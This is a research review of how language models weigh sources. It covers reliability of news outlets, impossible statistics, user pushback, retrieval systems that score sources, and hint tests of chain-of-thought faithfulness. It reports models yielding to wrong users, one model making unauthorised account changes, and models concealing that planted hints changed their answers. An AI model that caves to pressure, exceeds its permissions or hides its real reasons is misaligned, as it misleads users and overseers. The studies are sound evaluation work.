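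The models changed their answers by nearly the same amount whichever outlet gave the figure. When the question and the size of the error were matched, the more reliable outlet produced the bigger change only 51 or 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the size of the change had a correlation of 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true figures and away from false ones, but no better at telling reliable outlets from unreliable ones.

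An outlet's general reputation may be a weak guide to whether its figure for Angola in 1984 is right, so the ideal correlation here is probably well below 1. But popularity mattered more than reputation, even though it should matter less.

Ashkinaze and colleagues then had the models rate each outlet's reliability before answering again. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with published ratings, so they were only partly accurate. The changes in the models' answers correlated at only 0.46 with the models' own ratings, so the models also didn't make full use of those ratings.

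### Statistics that cannot be true

The content of a message can also show that its source is unreliable. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace message thread in which a senior colleague, an outside institution, an analyst and a third-party reference disagreed about a figure for customer retention, return on advertising or disease prevalence. The model had to give a single estimate. The analyst's message contained a bare figure, a sensible description of a method, the same description with valid statistics, or the same description with impossible statistics. In two further versions, it described an irrelevant method in technical language.

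In the retention thread, for instance, the analyst reported 75 per cent with a sample of 2,400 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from 74.97 to 75.03. The interval should extend about

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points, on either side, so the reported one is nearly 60 times too narrow. The advertising example takes more expertise. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven regions out of 14 for a campaign, so a test that compares the actual choice with all the others can't give a *p*-value below 1 ÷ 3,432, or about 0.0003. The analyst reported 0.00003.

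Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with a *Source Preference Index*. If *y* is the model's estimate, *a* the analyst's figure and *c* the average of the other sources that take a side, then

index = (*y* − *c*) ÷ (*a* − *c*)

An index of 0 means the model followed the others, and 1 means it followed the analyst. In one thread, the others averaged about 82 per cent and the analyst said 49. In its reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the analyst's interval as suspicious and unrealistically precise, but then gave his analysis significant weight and settled on an estimate of 52 to 55, which corresponds to an index between 0.82 and 0.91.

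Pradhan and Goley found that when the analyst disagreed with everyone else, impossible statistics gave him about 74 per cent of the extra influence that valid ones did. But when they showed the models his claim alone and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the flaw in the retention figures at least 95 per cent of the time. They counted only reviews that named the specific flaw, because the models criticised every valid claim too. They conclude that models can detect fabricated statistics but don't use this ability when they combine sources.

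Their results for the separate threads support this less evenly. The last three columns below give the analyst's share of all the sources' influence on Claude Opus 4.5, where equal weighting would be 25 per cent:

| Thread | Flaw identified in a review | Method, no statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
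| Public health | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

In the retention thread, impossible statistics gave the analyst no more influence over Opus than having no statistics, which is how Pradhan and Goley think a rational recipient should treat them. The same is true of Sonnet 4.5 and, to within a point, GPT-5.4. In the advertising thread, Opus rarely spotted the flaw even in a review, so it had little ability to detect the flaw in the first place. The public health thread is strong evidence that a model can have this ability and not use it. Opus nearly always caught the flaw in a review, yet the impossible statistics gave the analyst more influence than valid ones, and four of the other five models showed the same pattern.

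The models seldom expressed doubts in their reasoning. Opus questioned the impossible statistic in 15 per cent of its reasoning about retention and under 2 per cent of its reasoning about the other two threads. Even when it did, it still endorsed the analyst between 65 and 89 per cent of the time. Pradhan and Goley couldn't read GPT-5.4's reasoning. All six models are older than those in use now, so current models may do better.

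Pradhan and Goley also studied two of the models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1, with *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. They trained each probe on one kind of thread and tested it on another. Probes for whether the method suited the task scored 0.83 and 0.92, where guessing scores 0.5. Probes for whether the statistics were possible scored only 0.52 and 0.56, although similar probes averaged 0.87 and 0.88 when the model was reviewing the claim alone. Information about whether the statistics are possible seems to be present during a review and missing, or at least much harder to read, when the model is combining sources.

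These averages need some care because Pradhan and Goley counted reversed labels as a success. A probe trained on the retention claim separated valid from impossible statistics in the public health claim, but it labelled the valid ones impossible and the impossible ones valid. The models may therefore have been representing particular features, such as excessive precision, rather than impossibility in general. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled Qwen's input for the analyst's message and restored it one layer at a time. The recovery was almost the same for valid and impossible statistics, which fits the view that Qwen processed both as signs of competent analysis.

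### Corrections and pressure from users

The user can also be an unreliable source. For each of seven models, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, collected questions that the model consistently answered correctly and others that it consistently answered incorrectly. A simulated user then insisted on a wrong answer to the first set and the right answer to the second. The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or cited a textbook, using the same wording in both cases.

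Let *H* be the share of cases in which the model gives in to a user who is right, and *F* the share in which it gives in to one who is wrong. Basta and colleagues calculate

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The first number measures discrimination, and the second measures reluctance to give in to anyone. A model that gives in to 80 per cent of correct users and 20 per cent of incorrect ones has a *d′* of about 1.7 and a *c* of 0. One that gives in to 95 and 80 per cent has a *d′* of 0.8 and a *c* of −1.2. It accepts more corrections, but mainly because it accepts more of everything.

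The two GPT-6 Luna models were best at distinguishing users who were right from users who were wrong, with *d′* between 1.5 and 1.8, and abandoned a correct answer in at most 25 per cent of conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in to the user at least 96 per cent of the time, whether the user was right or wrong. A higher *d′* doesn't show that a model can recognise trustworthy users. The users had no track records and used the same words, so a model could discriminate mostly by reassessing the question. Grodniewicz distinguishes this kind of content filter from a source filter.

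Citations were a partial exception, because the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. A model that recognised the real ones could have used them to tell when the user was right. But citations made five of the seven models more likely to give in, and made four of them worse at telling when the user was right than when the user just disagreed. More forceful wording generally had little additional effect, though it made the two GPT-6 models give in less.

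Basta and colleagues also had the models act as customer-support agents, with a policy that allowed them to change an account only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five models never made an unauthorised change in 960 conversations each, including Llama, which had given in to nearly everyone who disputed its answers. If the conversations were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.3 per cent, but they were based on only 30 scenarios, so that bound is too tight. The models probably did better here because the policy specified which source to trust and the system message gave them something to check. Ministral 3B still made 58 unauthorised changes, 45 of them after the user claimed some authority.

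### Reacting to evidence and acting well on it

Even a model that becomes more cautious after a partner fails may take the wrong precaution. Chu and Huang tested seven models in 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or do the job without it. They specified every probability and cost, so they could calculate which action had the lowest expected cost. GPT-5.6 Sol chose that action in all three decisions in 96.9 per cent of scenarios. The next best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so in 81.5 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 62.3 per cent.

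In the paired histories, Gemini and Sonnet changed their decision exactly when they should have, but they didn't always choose the best option. In one pair, the best policy was to keep the ordinary contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after it failed. Both models were rightly more cautious after failure, but they were too cautious in both cases, choosing the performance contract after success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after failure.

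They also paid for tests that weren't worthwhile. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test a partner, Sonnet bought a test 29 times and Gemini 26 times. In one of these, the test cost 0.30 and would save only 0.046 on average. Of the 108 unnecessary tests that the seven models bought, 61 had no expected benefit even before subtracting the fee.

Sonnet was bad at learning about partners during ordinary work, though. In 15 scenarios, the best first move cost slightly more than the alternatives but revealed more about a partner. For example, relying on one adviser's route cost 1.860 on average, while reserving both advisers' routes cost 1.837. But relying on one showed whether that adviser was any good, which reduced the expected cost of all three decisions from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet made the best first move in one of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Sol did in all 15. Yet when the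 same kind of information was offered as an explicit audit, Sonnet chose it in all seven cases that Chu and Huang could compare. People do most of their monitoring without setting out to check anybody, so a model that monitors only when offered an audit would miss most of what people learn.

### How far a good record reaches

A record of accuracy on one topic needn't apply to another. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) invented a village where one man had correctly forecast the river level in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10. Six older models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely natural and spiritual explanations of local events were to be true. A recurring fever, for example, might come from goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground.

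All six models trusted the better forecaster more than the other man about new river levels, by 15 to 41 points. Five of them also trusted his natural explanations more, by 18 to 30 points, but his spiritual explanations by at most 6 points more. When he attributed his success to a river spirit instead of a measuring post, the models trusted his natural explanations less, and still trusted his spiritual explanations barely more than the other man's.

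The models may have treated the record as irrelevant to spirits, or assigned spirits such a low probability that no record could help. To separate these possibilities, Guan had the models answer as villagers in a world where spirits exist. The gap remained in four of the five models, even though the spiritual explanations now seemed fairly plausible, and disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began to trust the better forecaster about spirits if he said a spirit had helped him. These results rest on eight pairs of explanations and mostly on one answer per prompt, and some models' answers may reflect only the villager role they were given.

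It is reasonable for a model not to treat a source's record of river forecasts as evidence of its reliability about burial-ground spirits. Llama 3.3 70B didn't apply the record even to goat pens, which may be too narrow. The models' treatment of titles is harder to defend. Adults in 24 countries rated some meaningless New Age statements as more credible from a physicist than from a spiritual leader. The models mostly favoured the spiritual leader, but mostly favoured the physicist after Guan rewrote the statements in equally meaningless physics vocabulary. They seem to have given more credence to speakers whose language matched their titles.

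### What instructions change

Asking a model to rate a source first helps a little. In the study of news outlets, this raised the correlation between the outlet's reliability and the change in the model's answer from about 0.03 to 0.09. Zhang and colleagues got a much bigger improvement from two Qwen models and tested which part of their instructions caused it. Restating the relevant facts at the end of the prompt raised the effect of swapping the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Organising the facts into a ledger added little. Then adding a general principle for weighing evidence, which didn't mention the answer, raised the effect by another 39.2 and 47.2 points, to about 65 in both models.

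These models evidently could use the records when instructed how to. But a third, smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, responded to the swap by at most 0.6 points, whichever instructions it was given. The principle did make it respond more to whether reports were independent. The principle also weakened Qwen3.5-27B's response to the time of the event by about 12 points. Zhang and colleagues tried these instructions only on the three Qwen models.

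Pradhan and Goley told models to think critically, to check that the statistics were consistent, or to use a checklist that named the exact flaws. The first instruction had almost no effect. The other two made some models trust impossible statistics less, but those models generally trusted valid statistics less as well, so Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism.

That seems right about the second instruction, except for Opus 4.5, but too harsh on the checklist. With the checklist, Opus's index fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. The difference between the two grew from 0.01 to 0.22, and it also grew in the other five models. Opus became more sceptical of both kinds of statistics, but also better at telling them apart. The checklist is still not a practical remedy, because whoever writes it must already know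 what is wrong with the source.

Basta and colleagues told three models to change an answer only if re-examination or checkable evidence supported the change. When users claimed authority, Llama then gave in to those who were wrong 11 per cent of the time, down from 97, but it also accepted corrections from those who were right only 38 per cent of the time, down from 99. GPT-6 Luna became more reluctant to give in to anyone, but no better at telling right users from wrong ones. Llama did get better at this when users cited textbooks, although before the instruction it had given in to almost everybody.

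Supplying the exact probabilities doesn't guarantee better decisions either. When Chu and Huang gave models the correct probability of each state their partners could be in, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier mistakes but made three new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones.

### Identifying a source and being governed by its reliability

Qwen3.8-27B can correctly say which of two observers has the better record, which is a good reason to trust that observer. But it would choose the same observer's report if the records were reversed. So even when it chooses the report of the observer with the better record, the record can't be its reason, though a listener would naturally assume it was. An evaluator could detect this by swapping the records, but not by testing only for articulable reasons. Asking a model afterwards what influenced it may not help,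 since *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) found that newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, seldom attribute an answer to the suggestion that swayed it.

Defenders of the reasons account needn't approve of Qwen3.8-27B. Fricker wants recipients to defend the trust they actually have, and citing a fact that made no difference to that trust is a weak defence. Defenders of the account therefore have to care about counterfactual sensitivity too, because the model's answer doesn't show whether the reason it gives affected its trust.

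A model that responds to reliability without being able to identify it would best suit Goldberg, but such a model is harder to find. Opus 4.5's handling of the retention figures comes closest. It gave the impossible interval no weight, yet questioned it in only 15 per cent of its reasoning, so its written doubts probably don't fully explain why it disregarded the interval. But Opus could describe the flaw in a review. It resembles a traveller who doesn't think about why she distrusts a man but could explain it if asked, rather than one who has no idea why.

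GPT-6 Sol met both conditions in the swap test, so the gap isn't inherent in language models. But the scenario in that test included each observer's record. Neither Pradhan and Goley nor Ashkinaze and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol, so their studies don't show whether it would do as well with an impossible confidence interval or an unreliable newspaper, where it would have to notice the problem without being given a record.

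## Retrieval systems that score their sources

A retrieval system can compute a reliability score for each source and weight the source by that score, so a developer doesn't have to leave the weighting to the language model.

In the usual design, a search program converts the question and every stored document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then fetches the documents most similar to the question. A second program, the reranker, may improve their order. The language model reads the top few and writes an answer. The search ranks documents without regard to who wrote them, so a quack's page about chemotherapy can rank as high as a hospital's. Respectable sources can also disagree. *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (Li, Padman and Krishnan, 2026) studied real questions from transplant patients and found that a system's answer could depend on which institution's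 handbook it retrieved.

The system can use the scores to choose which sources to search or to rank the documents. It can also answer the question separately from each source and treat the answers as votes, giving more weight to those from better sources.

### Scores from agreement

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, proposed a way to score sources that nobody has fact-checked. It compares their answers to a set of test questions:

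1. Give each of the *N* sources a weight of 1.
2. Have the language model answer each question from one source at a time, or say that it doesn't know. Add up the weights behind each answer, and treat the answer with the highest total as correct.
3. Let *w* be the share of a source's answers that match the winners, ignoring "I don't know". Give the source a new weight, *v* = *Nw* − 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights stop changing.

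With nine sources, a source that matches the winning answer 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 7.1. One that matches it one time in nine, the rate expected from guessing among nine answers, gets 0. When a user asks a question, the system checks sources from the highest weight down until it finds four with relevant information, then takes a vote among them.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on three sets of questions, using artificial sources. In the hardest test, some of the nine sources were right 90 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent. These are the accuracies of a small Llama 3 model on *Natural Questions*, a set of real search queries:

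| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Equal votes | Estimated weights | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

The method works even though seven of the nine sources are nearly always wrong, because each bad source independently picked one of nine wrong answers. Two good sources would therefore agree on about 81 per cent of the questions they both answered, and two bad ones on only about 10 per cent. If the bad sources had all given the same wrong answers, they would have agreed on 82 per cent and would usually have outvoted the two good ones.

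Hwang and colleagues also scored two politicians and a social media account by checking their claims against news articles. The estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 from fact-checking. The researchers expect the method to work less well on specialised topics, which have fewer sources to compare.

### Five sites and a faulty leaflet

Suppose five websites answer five questions about Quorvane, the invented drug, and that everything on site A is right:

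| Site | Usual dose (mg) | Dose for weak kidneys (mg) | Hours between doses | Longest course (days) | Year approved | Matches | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 2019 | 5 of 5 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 2018 | 4 of 5 | 3 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 6 | 14 | 2019 | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| D | 20 | 5 | 8 | 14 | 2019 | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| E | 30 | 10 | 12 | 7 | 2019 | 3 of 5 | 2 |

The sites make different mistakes, so the right answer wins every vote and the weights reflect how accurate the sites are.

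Now suppose C took its figures from a faulty leaflet, and D and E replace theirs with figures from the same leaflet. The three sites outvote A and B on the first three questions:

| Site | Actually right | Matches | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| C, D and E | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 each |

Repeating the procedure widens the wrong dose's lead. It won the first round by 3 votes to 2, and it wins the second by 12 to 1. The three sites' scores rise because the sites agree with one another, which is bootstrapping by a group.

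Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, use a similar example to explain why a system should look for copying. Independent sources often share right answers, because each question has only one, but they rarely share the same wrong answer. Suppose C and D are each right 40 per cent of the time, and each question has nine equally likely wrong answers. If the sites are independent, the chance that they give the same wrong answer to a question is

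0.6 × 0.6 ÷ 9 = 0.04

If D copies 80 per cent of its answers from C, the chance is

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.488

Each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds that D is copying by about 12, while a shared right answer multiplies them by only 2.2. Three shared mistakes multiply them by about 1,800. The system can then give the copier's votes less weight.

But it has to know which shared answers are mistakes, which the vote was supposed to establish. Dong and colleagues alternate between estimating which answers are true and which sources are copying. DEPEN, an early version of this approach described in *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), starts from a majority vote. In the leaflet case, that would make A and B appear to share three mistakes, so they would look like copiers. C, D and E would look suspicious too, because they never disagree. Later rounds might correct the error, but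 five questions give the method little evidence. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that this kind of detection fails when sources copy a good source. That may do little harm until the good source makes a mistake and the copies repeat it.

A language model could instead read the pages and work out where their information came from. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) has a model trace each cited source to its "evidence root", such as a press release or a dataset, and requires at least two different roots. This would show that the three sites share a source if their pages mentioned the leaflet.

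*MIRAGE* (2026) reduces the benefit of repetition by giving a claim with *n* supporting sources log(1 + *n*) points. Three copies would still beat two independent sites, by 1.39 points to 1.10. *MIRAGE* also adds up to 0.35 points for a more trusted web domain, which would be just enough to reverse the result if the independent sites were on the best domains and the copies on the worst.

### Scores from feedback and source type

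Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, update scores according to whether the system's answers turn out to be right. Every source starts with a reliability score *R* of 10. After each answer, the system estimates how much each retrieved document *d* contributed, which gives a number *f*(*d*). Then

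*R* ← *R* + *f*(*d*) if the answer was correct

*R* ← *R* − *f*(*d*) if it was not

The reranker combines this score, scaled between 0 and 1, with the document's relevance. Models sometimes answer without using the documents, so a second score records how useful each source has been and affects how often the system searches it.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on *Natural Questions* with six sources, corrupted by 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent. After 500 warm-up questions, one version raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 30.6 to 42.7 per cent, close to the 44.2 per cent the model achieved with clean documents. All six sources covered the same material in that test. When they held different documents, accuracy rose only from 28.7 to 30.6 per cent, because the system sometimes favoured a reliable source that contained nothing relevant.

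Feedback can solve the leaflet problem. If someone finds out the right dose, every copying site whose documents contributed to the wrong answer loses points, however many sites give the same dose. But users often can't tell whether an answer is right. Suppose they accept 61 per cent of right answers and 53 per cent of wrong ones, like Palod's participants who saw no explanation, and each document gains a point when the answer is accepted and loses one when it is rejected. A source that is always right then gains 0.22 points per question on average, and one that is always wrong gains 0.06. The better source's lead still grows, but less than a twelfth as fast as with perfect feedback.

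Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon avoid the need for a track record by multiplying each document's similarity to the question by a fixed number for its type of source. They chose 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government sources, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. In a test with 120 health documents and ten questions, the share of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 48 to 72 per cent. The number of deliberately misleading documents among the 50 top-five results fell only from 16 to 14, and it rose for two questions.

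Multiplying similarity by a trust score lets a trust score near zero exclude a document. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a system that instead adds the two, so high enough similarity can make up for a trust score of zero. With the weights in the released version, the trust score had no effect.

### Scoring claims instead of sources

A false statement on a good site gets the same source score as the true ones around it. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, therefore score individual claims. Their system breaks documents into short statements of the form subject, relation, object, and a language model rates the credibility of each. The system then combines that rating with relevance:

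reliability = 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × credibility

It uses the highest-scoring statements to build chains of reasoning for questions that take several steps, such as identifying the cartoon character a deal concerned and then finding when that character first appeared.

Jiang and colleagues added one false document per question to three sets of such questions. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers with a small Llama model:

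| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Excluding documents that a model rated poorly | 38.6% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
| Reasoning chains, model's ratings | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| Reasoning chains, ideal ratings | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |

For the last row, the researchers gave high ratings to the original documents and low ratings to the false documents they had added. When a model produced the ratings instead, the chains beat simple exclusion by less than two points on HotpotQA. Much of the system's best performance therefore depends on knowing which documents are false.

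Repeating a false claim doesn't raise its credibility rating, so three copies of the leaflet would be rated no higher than one. But the model may be unable to detect that 40 mg of Quorvane is too much. Because it filters only on content, it would also give both halves of a matched pair the same rating.

Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, compare the retrieved documents with the model's own memory. They train a model to answer when either contains the answer and to say "I don't know" when neither does. During training, the system makes two estimates of whether there is support for an answer, one from memory alone and one with the documents. Suppose the first assigns 0.7 to "supported", 0.1 to "unsupported" and 0.2 to "uncertain", while the second assigns 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The conflict between them is

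κ = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.57

The training procedure gives such an example extra weight, unless the estimate with the documents is itself very uncertain.

Compared with the best earlier method tested, this method raised a combined score for answering and abstaining on three sets of questions from 0.465 to 0.545 with one model and from 0.524 to 0.604 with another. The first model improved because it answered more questions correctly and a larger share of its refusals were justified, not because it refused more often. But the method can't protect a model from a false document about a subject it has no knowledge of, because the document has nothing to contradict.

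### When a source or its label changes

A score satisfies the counterfactual condition only if it would change when the source became less reliable. The designs respond differently to four cases:

| Score based on | Good source turns bad | Forged label | New source | Source good on one topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | No change until the next estimate | Document gets the named source's weight | No weight until the next estimate | One weight for all topics |
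| Feedback | Falls gradually | Signatures make forgery harder | Starts at 10 | One score for all topics |
| Source type | Keeps the same prior | Document gets the false type's prior | 0.35 if the type is unknown | One prior for all topics |
| Credibility of claims | Only claims that seem false score lower | No effect | No effect | Each claim gets its own score |

The approach in *ERA* is similar to the last row, except that it depends on conflict with the model's memory.

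**A good source turns bad.** Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a hacked account could spread many falsehoods before their system next updates its scores. Frequent updates aren't enough if every document counts equally, because the feedback rule gives a source with 15 right answers out of 20 the same ten extra points whether its errors are spread out or all come at the end. One remedy is to make recent answers count for more. If the score starts at 0.5 and each new result makes up a tenth of the updated score, the source ends at 0.68 when every fourth answer is wrong and at 0.53 when the last five are wrong.

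**Forged labels.** Relabelling an AI-generated page as peer-reviewed more than triples its score in Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's system. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) removes documents with a trust score below 0.35, but a trusted label is worth 0.45 by itself. A forged label would get a document past this filter even if it scored zero for relevance and for consistency with other documents. Digital signatures make forgery harder, but they show who sent a document rather than whether it is true. A hacker who controls a trusted account can probably sign documents too.

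**New sources.** If unknown sources get a prior of 0.35, one whose document matches the question perfectly will still rank below a peer-reviewed source with a similarity of only 0.37. The system described in *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) gives unlisted websites a score of 0, and one of its filters admits only websites that score at least 0.7, so a new site can't pass that filter however accurate it is. Starting every source at a neutral score is fairer to new ones, but it also lets a discredited source start again under a new name.

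*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that keeps a separate record for each topic, since a source may be good on only one. An AI agent with an excellent record in coding starts at a neutral 0.5 in medicine. The drawback is that each record is shorter, which makes the agent's true success rate less certain. Nine right answers out of ten, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60 to 98 per cent. For high-stakes decisions, the system uses the bottom of such a range, so one right answer out of one counts as only 0.21.

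Jlassi and colleagues' system is a shared memory for AI agents. When two claims conflict, it averages three scores for each: how recent the claim is, how good its evidence is and how reliable its author has been on the topic. It keeps the claim with the higher average, or both claims if the averages are within 0.05 of each other. In an artificial test, it was right in 69.2 per cent of the cases it decided, compared with 58.8 per cent for always keeping the latest claim. However, it decided only 57.7 per cent of cases, while the latest-claim rule decided 96.6 per cent. The reliability scores improved both results. When the researchers gave every author the same neutral score, accuracy fell to 63.2 per cent and the system decided only 32.6 per cent of cases.

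### What a log would add

A score can determine what a system accepts without giving anyone a reason to trust the source. If the score meets the counterfactual condition and the system acts on it, Goldberg could accept it as monitoring. Fricker would want to know what the score is based on. Saying "its weight is 4" defends trust in a source no better than saying "I can tell", unless someone has evidence that sources with that weight are usually reliable.

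In the Quorvane example, site A has a weight of 4 when the sites are independent, because its answers were right. Site C has the same weight after the copying, because it agreed with two other sites that copied the same leaflet. A log of the questions, the answers and the sites on each side would show that C, D and E were on the same side every time. If the log also kept the pages, a pharmacist could find the leaflet and count it as one source. Three sources would then remain, and the same formula would give A a weight of 2, B 1.4 and the leaflet 0.2. The pharmacist could also give a reason for trusting A, which is that it agreed with another source that hadn't used the leaflet.

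Two of the systems keep logs of this kind. Lu and colleagues record every change of score, with information tracing it to the question that caused it, on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. Jlassi and colleagues store the component scores behind each decision so that an auditor can replay it. Replaying the claims one at a time always gave the same result. When several agents submitted claims at once, the system often made a different claim the active one, so an auditor would also need to know the order in which the system processed them.

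Lu and colleagues' signatures show that a change of score came from a genuine question, but not that the user judged the answer correctly. If a user approves a wrong dose taken from a leaflet, the ledger will permanently record that the leaflet was right. Someone who later learns the correct dose can still find that entry and work out which scores it raised.

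## Whether learned systems can state why they trust a source

A log can show why a scoring rule gave site A a weight of 4. A language model that weighs documents itself leaves no such log, though it will explain its choices if asked. Suppose a hospital's model finds two doses for Quorvane, one in the hospital's guideline and one in a rival manufacturer's brochure. It accepts the guideline's dose and explains that the guideline is more recent.

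The guideline's date is a plausible reason for accepting it, since newer guidelines are usually better. Giving that reason takes only general knowledge about sources, which Qwen3.8-27B showed when it named the observer with the better record. Identifying the reason that actually led the model to accept the guideline is harder. The model may have picked the guideline because it came first in the prompt, then mentioned the date because people often give that sort of reason. The model's behavior should also fit the reason it gives. If the guideline had been older than the brochure, the model should have stopped accepting it, or at least become less sure.

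A model that states its true reason for trusting a source will often also respond when that reason is removed, but it can do either without the other. It may correctly say that it accepted a hospital's information because of the date, even if it would have relied on the hospital's good name without a date. Another model might respond perfectly to dates and still cite the hospital's good name when asked for its reason. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes a related distinction between reasoning that could determine an answer and reasoning that the model uses to reach it.

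### Planting a hint

Researchers call a model's stated reason for an answer *faithful* if it is what caused the model to give that answer. They usually can't observe the cause directly, so they introduce one they control. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

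In 2025, Chen and colleagues did this with two models that reason in writing before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The five hints that Young put into words changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs. Another model then judged whether the reasoning depended openly on the hint:

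| Hint | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

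The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and model size hardly predicted them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its earlier figure, but this doesn't show that it had improved, because Young's hints were more explicit and the judging was probably more generous.

The professor's opinion is the hint most like ordinary testimony, and the result depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging it. Young also used a cruder method, which accepted any phrase such as "the professor believes" and gave an acknowledgement rate of 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. The models apparently mentioned the professor nearly every time, but in almost half the cases they then argued for the answer as though they had reached it independently. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) used a judge that looked for any reference to a professor,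 which a model can make without admitting that it relied on one.

Users often see only the final answer, which reveals much less than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint only in their reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases, only in the answer in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. In total, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 88 per cent of cases and the answer in about 33 per cent.

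Fricker wouldn't object to that silence by itself, because she asks recipients to defend their trust only when someone challenges it. *Did the Model Use That?* tests her condition more closely by questioning the model afterwards. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a stricter test. An authority's opinion made three small models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose a particular wrong option. The researchers then kept the model's answer fixed and reversed the opinion, so that only the explanation could change. If a model credits the authority in both versions, its explanation doesn't depend on what the authority said.

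Hint tests also miss many cases in which a model relies on a source. Young counted only cases in which the model switched from its original answer to a wrong one, but people mostly rely on sources that are right. A model that would have reached the correct answer anyway may still have taken it from the professor this time. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) has the same gap. Its detector registered the use of a hint only if the reasoning named the hint or the answer was wrong, and 72 per cent of the hints were right. As models improve, they are also misled by planted hints less often, so these tests have fewer cases to count.

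### What models say about sources and which ones they follow

Another way to check a stated reason is to compare a model's general opinion of two kinds of source with its choices between them. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) did this for 13 models and 15 contrasts, such as a newspaper against a named individual. In 139 of the 195 combinations, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as its choices but stronger. In 38, nearly one in five, the model called one kind of source more credible but followed the other. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found a similar mismatch in GPT-4.1-Mini, which seemed to favour social media accounts with fewer followers when asked directly but in practice gave more weight to accounts with more followers.

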